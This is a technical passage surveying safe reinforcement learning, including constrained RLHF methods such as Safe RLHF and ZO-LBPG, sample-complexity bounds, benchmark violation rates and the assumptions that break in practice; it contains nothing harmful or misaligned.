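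The assumptions are hard to carry over to the robots in this section. A walking robot has a continuous range of states and can't predict exactly where a movement will take it, so it can't plan a route that stays within certified states. Even on a grid, safety depends on the designer's choice of $\ell$. If the hazard can change by 0.2 from one cell to the next but the designer enters 0.08, the neighbour in the example could have a hazard of 0.65, and the rover would drive into it because it had been certified as safe.

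## Training language models on human feedback without leaving the limits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats a language model as a policy. The state is the prompt and the conversation so far, the action is the model's response, and the reward is how helpful people find it. Adding limits on harm, such as toxic language or leaked private data, turns the problem into a CMDP. The reward and the cost must both be learned from people's judgments, such as which of two responses is better, because neither is given as a number.

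An unsafe policy usually does less damage in language model training than on a robot, because its responses go only to evaluators. Limits during training matter more if the model learns from live users or if developers might release an intermediate version.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added cost limits to RLHF in *Safe RLHF*. They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, since a refusal can be both the safest answer and the least helpful. They used these judgments to train a reward model and a cost model, which gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. They then trained the language model with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier on the cost.

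"Safe RLHF" first requires every response to have a cost of at most zero. The paper describes this as hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limits the average cost instead, which is the usual CMDP constraint $J_C\le d$.

Over three rounds of training, Safe RLHF reduced the share of harmful responses on its evaluation prompts from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* points out that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. In the third round, the cost model also classified only about 86 percent of test responses correctly.

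### Gradients from preferences

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do without reward and cost models. They assume a known link function $\sigma$, which converts a difference in return into the probability that an evaluator prefers one response:

$$\Pr(\tau'\text{ preferred to }\tau)=\sigma\big(R(\tau')-R(\tau)\big),\qquad\text{usually}\quad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

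The agent can invert this function to get the difference in return between two responses. If 60 percent of evaluators prefer the new response, its return is higher by about $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. Asking evaluators which response is more harmless gives the difference in cost in the same way. When they are asked whether a single response is acceptable, the share of yes answers gives that response's margin, $d-C(\tau)$.

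One of their two methods, NPGPD-HF, needs comparisons for every action in every state, which is feasible for a small tabular problem but not for a language model. The other, ZPGPD-HF, is a zeroth-order method. At each update, it shifts the parameters slightly in one random direction, and evaluators compare responses from the shifted and unshifted policies.

Liu and colleagues bound the average violation for both methods. Apart from errors due to truncated trajectories and a finite number of evaluators, the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ for NPGPD-HF and as $p/T^{1/4}$ for ZPGPD-HF, where $T$ is the number of updates and $p$ is the number of parameters. Their experiment used a simulated problem with 10 states and 4 actions, so $p=40$. Ignoring constants, reducing $p/T^{1/4}$ to 0.1 would take about 26 billion updates.

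Like other primal-dual methods, both can run unsafe policies while the Lagrange multiplier on the safety constraint adjusts. ZPGPD-HF also runs the shifted policies, which its violation bound doesn't cover. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence of the last iterate for a method whose updates use a prediction of the next gradient, which makes training more stable. This result doesn't guarantee that the earlier policies are safe.

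### One update of ZO-LBPG

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* requires every policy that produces a response during training to be feasible. Its method, ZO-LBPG, is the log-barrier method LB-SGD with human judgments in place of measured rewards and costs. Each update works as follows:

1. Generate $N_c$ responses with the current policy and ask $M_c$ evaluators whether each one meets each limit. Convert each response's share of yes answers into a margin, average over responses, and subtract an error allowance $w_c$. This gives a cautious margin for each limit.
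2. For $N$ of these responses, draw a separate random direction $v_n$ of length 1 and shift the parameters by $\mu v_n$. Generate a second response to the same prompt with the same random seed.
3. Ask $M$ evaluators which response in each pair is more helpful and which is more harmless. Convert their answers into differences in return, $\Delta_n$, and estimate the gradient by
$$\hat g=\frac{p}{\mu}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Delta_n v_n .$$
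Do the same for each cost.
4. Combine the gradients and cautious margins into a barrier gradient. Take a step along it with LB-SGD's rule, which uses up at most half of any margin.

Step 1 has to convert the evaluators' answers into a margin for each response before averaging across responses. Suppose one response has a margin of 3 and another has a margin of −1, so the average is 1. With the usual link function, 95 percent of evaluators accept the first response and 27 percent accept the second. Pooling the answers gives 61 percent acceptance, which converts to a margin of only 0.45. The agent therefore needs many evaluators for every response as well as many responses.

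Unanimous panels are also a problem because the inverse function is infinite at 100 percent. Earlier methods clipped extreme shares to a cutoff before inverting them. ZO-LBPG instead replaces the curve beyond the cutoff with a straight line that continues its slope. This makes the function smooth, and the bound on its bias then shrinks as $1/M$, compared with only $1/\sqrt M$ for clipping.

The gradient formula works because a small shift changes the return by about $\mu\langle\nabla J,v_n\rangle$, so each pair measures the slope in one direction. The average of $v_nv_n^\top$ over all directions is the identity matrix divided by $p$, and the factor $p/\mu$ cancels both the $1/p$ and the $\mu$.

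If all pairs shared one direction, as in ZPGPD-HF, the estimate would always lie along that direction, regardless of the true gradient. With eight parameters, the typical error would be about 2.6 times the gradient's length, even with unlimited evaluators. Such an estimate is correct on average over many updates, but it can't be used to certify that the next step is safe. Using 512 separate directions reduces this source of error to about 12 percent of the gradient's length.

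Using the same seed reduces the noise in each comparison. A language model draws each token at random, so two responses differ even when the policies are identical. With shared random numbers, the responses match until the two policies first choose different tokens. When the shift is small, most pairs are identical and add no sampling noise. Reducing $\mu$ to a tenth then raises the variance from sampling responses about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for independent responses. The shared seed doesn't reduce the noise from evaluators, who still answer at random when the responses are equally good.

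### A theorem that covers the shifted policies

Let $h_i$ be the margin to limit $i$ and $\eta$ the barrier strength. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-T\delta$, every update $k$, limit $i$ and pair $n$ satisfies

$$h_i(\theta_k)\ge c\,\eta\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_i(\theta_k+\mu v_{k,n})\ge \frac{c\,\eta}{2},\qquad c=\frac32\Big(\frac{\ell}{18\,mS}\Big)^m .$$

As in the log-barrier section, $m$ is the number of limits, $S$ bounds the length of every return's gradient, and $\ell$ is the rate at which some direction lowers all the costs near their limits. The failure probability $\delta$ covers all the estimates in one update.

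The proof for the iterates follows the one for LB-SGD. The shifted policies require one more step. A shift of length $\mu$ changes a cost return by at most $\mu S$, and the theorem requires $\mu\le c\eta/(2S)$, so a shifted policy loses at most half of the guaranteed margin.

The safety theorem assumes:

- a known starting policy with a positive margin for every limit
- the extended MFCQ, so that there is always a way back from the boundary
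- bounded first and second derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities
- a known, smooth and strictly increasing link function, with independent answers from evaluators
- the ability to generate both responses in a pair with the same random numbers
- enough responses and evaluators to keep the estimation errors small.

Compared with LB-SGD, the new risk is that the assumed link function is wrong. Suppose evaluators are more lenient than the agent assumes, so that their log-odds of accepting a response are always 0.5 higher than it expects. Every estimated margin is then 0.5 too high, and asking more evaluators doesn't reduce this error.

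ZO-LBPG also converges to a nearly optimal feasible policy if relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy holds and the transfer error is bounded. As with LB-SGD, the barrier can greatly magnify the transfer error.

### How much the number of parameters matters

To bring the optimization error down to order $\varepsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor, ZO-LBPG needs about

$$\varepsilon^{-6}+p^3\varepsilon^{-5}\ \text{ responses}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon^{-8}+p^5\varepsilon^{-7}\ \text{ human answers.}$$

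The first term in each sum comes from estimating the margins, which the agent must estimate to within about $\varepsilon^2$. It must estimate the gradients only to within about $\varepsilon$, but their noise grows with $p$.

The ZO-LBPG paper calls the leading terms "dimension-free" because they don't contain $p$. They are the leading terms only as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero with $p$ fixed. Ignoring constants, the terms with $p$ are larger unless $\varepsilon$ is below $p^{-3}$ for responses and $p^{-5}$ for human answers.

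| Parameters | Error below which the first term dominates, for responses | The same, for human answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| 18 | 0.0002 | 0.0000005 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ |

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, even for a policy with eight parameters, the second term is 51 times the first for responses and about 3,300 times the first for human answers. With a million parameters, the formula gives $10^{37}$ human answers. The claim holds in the limit, but it has little bearing on any language model that someone might train.

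The first terms also depend indirectly on $p$. The number of updates is proportional to $1/\mu_F$, where $\mu_F$ is a lower bound on the non-zero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. These eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the score. If that length stays bounded while the number of independent directions grows, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue has to shrink, and the number of updates rises.

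### The synthetic experiment

The first test used a simulated problem with six states, three actions and three limits. The policy was a tabular softmax with 18 parameters. The agent started with the uniform policy, which had margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26 and a return of 3.87. The best feasible return was 5.31.

The baseline was ZPGPD-HF, extended to handle three limits and improved by using a separate direction for each pair. Both methods ran for 2,000 updates with ten random seeds. The low-noise setting used 2,048 trajectories for the margins, 1,024 pairs and 64 simulated evaluators per question. The high-noise setting used 512 trajectories, 256 pairs and 8 evaluators.

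| Method | Noise | Iterates over a limit | Worst margin of an iterate | Worst margin of a shifted policy | Final gap to the best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | Low | 0% | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | High | 0% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.93 |
| ZPGPD-HF | Low | 66.6% | −0.118 | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| ZPGPD-HF | High | 68.9% | −0.179 | −0.242 | 0.18 |

ZO-LBPG kept every policy within the limits, but it closed only about 60 percent of the initial gap in return with low noise and 35 percent with high noise. ZPGPD-HF came much closer to the best return but broke a limit at two updates in three. Its average margin over the second half of training was close to zero, as its theory predicts. The researchers chose its step sizes for this property, which seems fair. In every setting they tried, at least a third of the policies broke a limit.

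Sharing seeds improved the baseline's gradient estimates, but 64.1 percent of its iterates still broke a limit, so its oscillating Lagrange multipliers are a more likely cause of the violations than poor gradient estimates. For ZO-LBPG, shared seeds reduced the final gap from 0.65 to 0.58, and doubling the number of pairs reduced it further to 0.48. In the low-noise setting, one run used about 1.3 billion simulated answers to train 18 parameters.

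### The language-model experiment

The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about three billion parameters. The researchers froze these and trained an eight-parameter adapter that shifted the model's internal activations at four points. They built the adapter from examples of safe and unsafe responses, and of more and less helpful ones, so that its few parameters would affect helpfulness and harmlessness. An adapter built from the model's weights alone had almost no effect on either.

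The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of prompts and responses with safety labels. Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models supplied the underlying scores, on scales from 0 to 5. For each question, 256 simulated evaluators answered at random, with probabilities set by these scores, and the agent saw only these answers. The policy started with a margin of about 0.89 and a helpfulness score of 2.39. ZO-LBPG and ZPGPD-HF each ran for 300 updates with three seeds, and a run without a limit served as a reference.

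| Method | Iterates with a negative estimated margin | Smallest estimated margin | Helpfulness over the last 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.025 | 2.74 |
| ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.512 | 2.94 |
| No limit | 91.7% | −1.029 | 3.52 |

Some of ZPGPD-HF's advantage in helpfulness came from unsafe policies. Its feasible iterates alone averaged 2.86, which is still above ZO-LBPG.

ZO-LBPG's smallest estimated margin was 0.025, but each estimate had a standard error of about 0.05, so that one can't show that its policy was feasible. But the margin settled near 0.17, and with this much noise, the lowest of several hundred estimates would fall close to zero even if the true margin stayed at that level. The results are therefore consistent with a run that was safe throughout, but they don't prove it.

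The evidence for the shifted policies is weaker. Each produced only one response per update, so the researchers could estimate only the average margin across them. One shifted policy could have been over the limit while the others offset it in the average.

Neither experiment met the conditions of the theorem. In the synthetic test, $\delta$ was 0.05 and $T$ was 2,000, so the guaranteed probability, $1-T\delta$, was −99. In the language-model test, it was −29.

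The researchers also replaced the theorem's error allowances with ones based on measured standard errors. In the low-noise synthetic setting, the theorem's formula gives an allowance of about 1,270 for each margin, although no return in that problem can exceed 6.7. The formula is loose because the inverse link function is very steep where nearly all evaluators agree, and the bound uses the steepest slope everywhere.

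The experiment set the smoothness constant to 0.5, five times the largest curvature measured during the runs, while the theorem's formula gives about 111. Someone training a new model safely wouldn't have these measurements in advance. The shifts were also far larger than the theorem allows. With three limits and $\eta=0.05$, the theorem permits shifts of at most about 0.0000005, even with the measured bound on the gradient, but the experiment never used one below 0.05.

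### What an average limit permits in single responses

All these guarantees limit the average harm of a policy's responses. In the language-model experiment, average harmlessness had to be at least 2.25 out of 5. Responses that the cost model classes as harmful score below about 1.7. If a policy's harmless responses scored 4 and its harmful ones scored 1, 58 percent of its responses could be harmful and it would still meet the limit. The limit also averages over prompts, so good answers to common questions can offset dangerous answers to rare ones.

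One remedy is to give each harmful response a cost of 1 and each harmless one 0, so that the limit applies to the rate of harmful responses. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) studies such limits on harm and on refusals for models that process images and text. It uses GRPO, a policy gradient method that generates several responses to each prompt and standardizes their rewards within the group.

The paper describes two ways the multiplier can rise without making the model safer. In one case, an automated scorer overstated the refusal rate by 0.16. The multiplier on refusals rose to between 1.5 and 3.0, although the model wrongly refused only 2 percent of the time, and harm was 7.6 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for ordinary GRPO. In the other case, the multiplier on harm scaled all the rewards in a group by the same factor, which standardization then removed. That multiplier rose to between 3.2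 and 4.7 with no effect on the policy, and harm was 10.2 percent. A proof about the multiplier doesn't help in this case, because the training method cancels the multiplier's effect. The paper proposes a version of GRPO that corrects both faults.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how often individual cases get worse during supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from fixed examples instead of its own responses. For each prompt in a safety dataset, they define the loss as how much less likely the desired safe response has become since fine-tuning began. Because an average loss of 0.1 still allows nearly 10 percent of prompts to have a loss above 1, they require the loss to stay below a threshold on all but a small share of prompts.

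A share of prompts jumps as single cases cross the threshold, so it has no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller. In their main experiments, which allow 5 percent of prompts to exceed a loss of 0.1, the replacement works out to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n[\text{loss}_i]_+\le 0.005 .$$

This is again an average, but improvements on some prompts can't offset losses on others. It is also strict, because a loss just above 0.1 on 5 percent of prompts would bring the average to the limit even if the rest had none.

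At each update, their method changes the ordinary fine-tuning step as little as possible while keeping the predicted value of this average within the limit. With exact values and infinitely small steps, a model that starts within the limit stays there. Real training uses small random batches, and the researchers acknowledge that the resulting noise can cause violations. Their settings also let a single step use up the whole predicted margin, much as CPO does, so a small error can break the limit. They suggest aiming for a slightly tighter limit. Even a perfectly enforced limit would cover only the prompts in the dataset and the likelihood of their reference answers, not everything the model might write.

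Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the model generates its response. This avoids unsafe versions of the model during training, but the safety of each response then depends on how well the method calibrates that trade-off.

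## What the guarantees cost in data and where their assumptions fail

Researchers usually measure how much data a guarantee requires by its sample complexity, the rate at which the number of samples grows as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Ni and Kamgarpour compared seven policy gradient methods this way. The table below reorders their comparison by type of guarantee and adds four results for agents that learn from ordinary episodes. A simulator here means a program that can start the environment from any chosen state and action, which a real machine can't do.

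C-NPG-PDA is Bai and colleagues' method with the tightened limit. Two other primal-dual methods are PD-ANPG, which takes accelerated gradient steps, and PD-NAC, which uses a learned critic. Log-linear policies are softmax policies with linear features.

| Method | Policy class | Samples | Guarantee on cost | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | Tabular softmax | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Averaged violation at most $\varepsilon$ | Yes |
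| PD-ANPG | Fisher non-degenerate | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | Averaged violation at most $\varepsilon$ | Yes |
| CRPO | Neural softmax | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Averaged violation at most $\varepsilon$ | Yes |
| PD-NAC | Tabular softmax | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Averaged violation at most $\varepsilon$ | No |
| C-NPG-PDA | Fisher non-degenerate | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | Averaged violation zero | No |
| RPG-PD | Log-linear | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ | Last iterate feasible | Yes |
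| Müller and colleagues (2024) | Tabular | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ | Last iterate at most $\varepsilon$ over | No |
| Zuo and colleagues (2026) | Tabular | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Last iterate at most $\varepsilon$ over | No |
| Tran and colleagues, fresh data for each policy | Log-linear, exact fit | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | Last iterate at most $\varepsilon$ over | No |
| Tran and colleagues, reused data | Log-linear, exact fit | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Last iterate at most $\varepsilon$ over | No |
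| LB-SGD | Relaxed Fisher non-degenerate | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Every iterate feasible, with high probability | No |

LB-SGD has a sample complexity of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for C-NPG-PDA. Ignoring constants, that is a million samples versus ten thousand at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the difference to safe exploration.

### Why the rates are not like for like

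C-NPG-PDA's rate applies to an average over its iterates, while LB-SGD returns a single policy. C-NPG-PDA's theorem assumes full Fisher non-degeneracy, which tabular softmax policies never satisfy. LB-SGD's theorem assumes only the relaxed form, but it also requires a known safe starting policy and the extended MFCQ.

The exponent in a sample bound is also a poor measure of how hard a guarantee is to achieve. RPG-PD is proven to need $\varepsilon^{-14}$ samples to make only the last policy feasible, while LB-SGD makes every policy feasible with $\varepsilon^{-6}$. The stronger guarantee can't be easier to achieve under the same conditions, so the difference must come from the assumptions and the proofs.

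In their paper on dual descent, Lu and colleagues compare last-iterate methods by the number of gradient evaluations rather than samples, so their rate of $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ isn't in the table. RPG-PD needs $\varepsilon^{-6}$ gradient evaluations, so estimating the quantities from samples multiplies that by another $\varepsilon^{-8}$.

Many of these rates also require a policy class with almost no approximation error. According to Lu and colleagues, the permitted error is of order $\varepsilon^4$ for their own method with log-linear policies, $\varepsilon^8$ for RPG-PD and $\varepsilon^{16}$ for the augmented Lagrangian method. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, the last bound is $10^{-16}$, about the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

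### Whether safety during learning must cost more

No lower bound in this literature shows that safe exploration with policy gradient methods requires $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the extra samples come from the safety requirement or from their algorithm and its analysis. The general lower bound is $\varepsilon^{-2}$, which applies even to learning without constraints.

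Results for finite problems suggest that safety need not worsen the exponent. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) introduces OptPess-LP, which keeps every policy feasible with high probability. Its regret, the total return it loses compared with the best feasible policy, grows only as $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, so reaching an average loss of $\varepsilon$ per episode takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes. However, the algorithm has to learn a model of the environment and solve a large linear program. The same paper's primal-dual version needs about as little computation as a policy gradient method, but it exceeds the safety limit in the first episodes.

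*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) shows how safety can cost only a constant factor. The agent mixes its learning policy with a known safe policy of cost $\beta$. If $w$ is the upper confidence bound on the learning policy's cost and exceeds the limit $d$, the safe policy gets the weight

$$\frac{w-d}{w-\beta}.$$

Suppose the cost limit is 10, the safe policy has a cost of 2, and no policy can have a cost above 100. At first the agent must assume that the learning policy's cost could be 100, so it gives the safe policy 92 percent of the weight. This weight falls to 56 percent when the upper bound on the learning policy's cost reaches 20, and to zero when the bound reaches 10. The learning policy always keeps at least 8 percent of the weight, so mixing in the safe policy reduces its data by a factor of at most 12.5, however small $\varepsilon$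 is.

That factor depends on the margin of the safe policy. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) proves that some such dependence is unavoidable when limits apply at every step. Its algorithm is safe at each step and has almost the same regret as learning without limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) proves a lower bound in which total violation grows at least as fast as $\sqrt K$. Such a bound can't apply to an agent that knows a safe policy, because the agent could keep running that policy. Knowing a safe policy at the start therefore improves what an agent can achieve, as well as making the proof easier.

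### What a feasible final policy costs

For finite problems, researchers know the price of a feasible final policy almost exactly. Liu, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $\zeta$ for the largest margin that any policy achieves, their algorithm needs about

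$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ episodes (relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ episodes (strict)}.$$

The relaxed rate matches the lower bound for learning without constraints, so constraints that allow small violations make the problem no harder in this sense. The strict rate matches a lower bound for agents with a simulator, if we treat $H$ as equivalent to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

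The strict rate exceeds the relaxed one by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$ because the agent must aim below the limit. If its cost estimate may be off by $e$, it must aim $e$ below the limit to rule out violations. By the mixing argument used earlier for tightened limits, this lowers its return by at most $eH/\zeta$. To keep that loss within $\varepsilon$, the agent must reduce $e$ to $\varepsilon\zeta/H$, and substituting this error into the relaxed rate gives the strict one.

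With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the relaxed formula gives 10 million episodes. A margin of 2 raises this to 250 million, and a margin of 0.5 raises it to 4 billion.

None of this makes the learning itself safe. Liu, Li and Yang bound the violation during learning only as a signed sum, and their agent deliberately underestimates costs to encourage exploration. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, also for finite problems, that the final policy and every policy run during exploration are feasible. When the costs are unknown, its agent runs a known safe policy while it estimates them.

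### How large the constants are

Ni and Kamgarpour's full bound for LB-SGD, apart from logarithmic factors, is of order

$$\frac{1}{\mu_F\,\varepsilon^{6}\,\ell^{6m}\,(1-\gamma)^{10+12m}} .$$

For one limit and $\gamma=0.9$, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$ is $10^{22}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and both $\mu_F$ and $\ell$ equal to 1, the formula gives $10^{28}$ trajectories. At a million trajectories per second, collecting them would take about 300 trillion years. Each additional limit multiplies the number of trajectories by $10^{12}$.

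This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because $\ell$, which measures how steeply costs fall on the way back from a limit, can be larger than 1. Cost gradients can be as large as $G/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $G$ bounds the policy's score. If $\ell$ were that large and $G=1$, it would cancel 12 of the 22 powers of $1-\gamma$, but the formula would still give $10^{16}$ trajectories.

Other methods have similar constants. With an exact fit, the reused-data bound of Tran and colleagues contains $H^{16}/(\xi^6\varepsilon^6)$, where $\xi$ is the margin in Slater's condition. For episodes of 10 steps, a margin of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $10^{22}$ episodes. The factor of 100 between $\varepsilon^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon^{-4}$ hardly matters at this scale. Practical training uses far less data than the theorems require, so only experiments can show how safe it is.

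### How often implementations break the limit

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and most results average ten runs. A final policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. PPO-Lagrangian adds a gradually adjusted price on cost to PPO, PPO-PID adjusts the price with a controller that damps its swings, and FOCOPS is a trust-region method. These are the results for five of the safe methods and for PPO:

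| Method | Safe final policy (of 24 task versions) | Highest reward while safe |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 3 | 2 |

A safe final policy doesn't imply safe training. For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured the strong violation at the easiest level, as the average excess throughout training. On a humanoid task with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O all exceeded the limit during training but satisfied it at the end. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS stayed within the limit but barely learned the task. On two navigation tasks, all four methods noticeably exceeded the limit.

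P3O learned fastest on average but also had the most constraint violation on every task but one. PPO-PID had less violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit, so damping the multiplier helped. None of the four methods guarantees that every iterate is feasible, so these violations don't contradict any theorem. The benchmark includes no log-barrier method.

Smaller studies found similar patterns. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tested agents that choose among controllers for a drone and a building. The comparison methods started with zero penalty on cost and exceeded the limit at first, which made their early rewards look good. Later they exceeded it about four times as often as the proposed method on the drone and nine times as often on the building. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained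 Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most algorithms had difficulty finding a consistently safe policy because they oscillated near the limit.

Experiments with few runs are weak evidence of safety. Tomilin and colleagues found that with five runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for a final score extended about 22 percent either side of the mean. On the hardest tasks, it still extended about 30 percent with twenty runs. The problem is worse for rare failures. If a method stays safe in all of five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

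### Unknown smoothness and unsafe starts

LB-SGD takes the smoothness constant as an input. If a network's score can reach a length of 100 and $\gamma=0.99$, Ni and Kamgarpour's formula gives a constant of at least $10^8$, which limits the step size to at most $10^{-8}$. For most deep networks, no one has a usable bound on the score.

Engineers therefore choose step sizes by trial. In Tomilin and colleagues' tests, the final costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit under most settings, but rewards were much more sensitive. On a task where the agent pushes a block, reducing how far PPO may change its action probabilities raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. But each new setting requires another training run, and on a real robot the violations in every run would count toward the total.

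The assumption of a safe starting policy usually fails too. *SHAPO* (2026) notes that deep methods of this kind start from a random policy, and it aims to reduce the total cost incurred during training instead of keeping every policy within a limit. Starting from a skilled but unsafe policy doesn't necessarily help. When Tomilin and colleagues initialized safe methods with a policy PPO had trained without limits, every method except FOCOPS ended above the limit on a robot-arm task. Wendl and colleagues avoided the problem by preparing a cautious policy for their race car beforehand.

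### Critics that underestimate cost

The error bounds for LB-SGD apply to averages of observed costs, but most deep methods rely on a learned critic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* compared the cost critics of CPO and a primal-dual method with the true costs, measured over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both critics consistently and substantially underestimated the cost during training.

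Noise alone can produce this bias when the agent picks actions with low estimated cost. Suppose two actions have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal chance. The lower estimate is 8 three times in four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. A critic that learns from its own predictions for the next state also passes such errors back to earlier states. At $\gamma=0.99$, an underestimate of 0.1 introduced at every step can accumulate to a total of 10.

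The paper's remedy, MICE, adds a cost near stored unsafe states. It kept the average cost within the limit throughout training on four simulated running tasks with speed limits. Adding a fixed cost instead didn't work as well, and adding 5 led to more frequent violations than adding 3. An engineer therefore can't simply add a large safety factor to the critic, and has to make its estimates pessimistic in the right places.

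### Data that are not independent

The usual tail bounds assume independent trajectories from the current policy. Many implementations reuse old data instead, because new data are hard to collect. Tomilin and colleagues tested an off-policy method, which learns from data that earlier policies collected, and their agent used each transition about 16 times. Simple averages of such data can reflect the cost of the old policies instead of the current one.

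Reusing data can be very efficient if the analysis accounts for the reuse. In Tran and colleagues' method, it improves the rate from $\varepsilon^{-10}$ to $\varepsilon^{-6}$, a factor of 10,000 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. But their proof assumes a known structure for the environment, and they leave neural actor-critic methods to future work.

Evaluations of off-policy methods can also miss violations, because the policy that collects the data may differ from the one that researchers evaluate. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports safety cost separately for data collection and evaluation. On one or more of its speed-limit tasks, the comparison methods had higher costs during data collection because their exploration was unconstrained. The proposed method kept the collection cost near the limit, especially in the middle and late phases of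 training.

### Changing environments and wrong costs

Nearly all the proofs assume that the environment stays fixed, and a small change can erase a certified margin. Suppose a policy has a cost return of 0 with $\gamma=0.99$, and then a worn part gives each step a 0.1 percent chance of leading to a state where every later step costs 1. The cost return rises to about 9, but an agent that relies on data from before the change would still calculate 0.

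*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* allows rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, but its safety proof assumes that the transition probabilities and the distribution of costs stay fixed. The *CRAX* results don't establish how the methods would perform if a task's rules changed during a run, because the main tests keep those rules fixed.

The cost signal can also be wrong. The MICE experiments used exact costs from the simulator, and the paper acknowledges that real cost signals may be noisy or inaccurate. Random noise averages out with enough data, but systematic errors don't. If a robot's sensor misses one collision in five, a policy whose measured cost equals the limit of 10 has a true cost of 12.5.

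A cost function can also leave out a kind of harm. In the block-pushing task in *CRAX*, the agent incurs a cost when it touches a hazard, but the block can pass through hazards freely. This is harmless in the simulation, but a warehouse robot trained with the same cost function could push a crate into a person without recording a violation.
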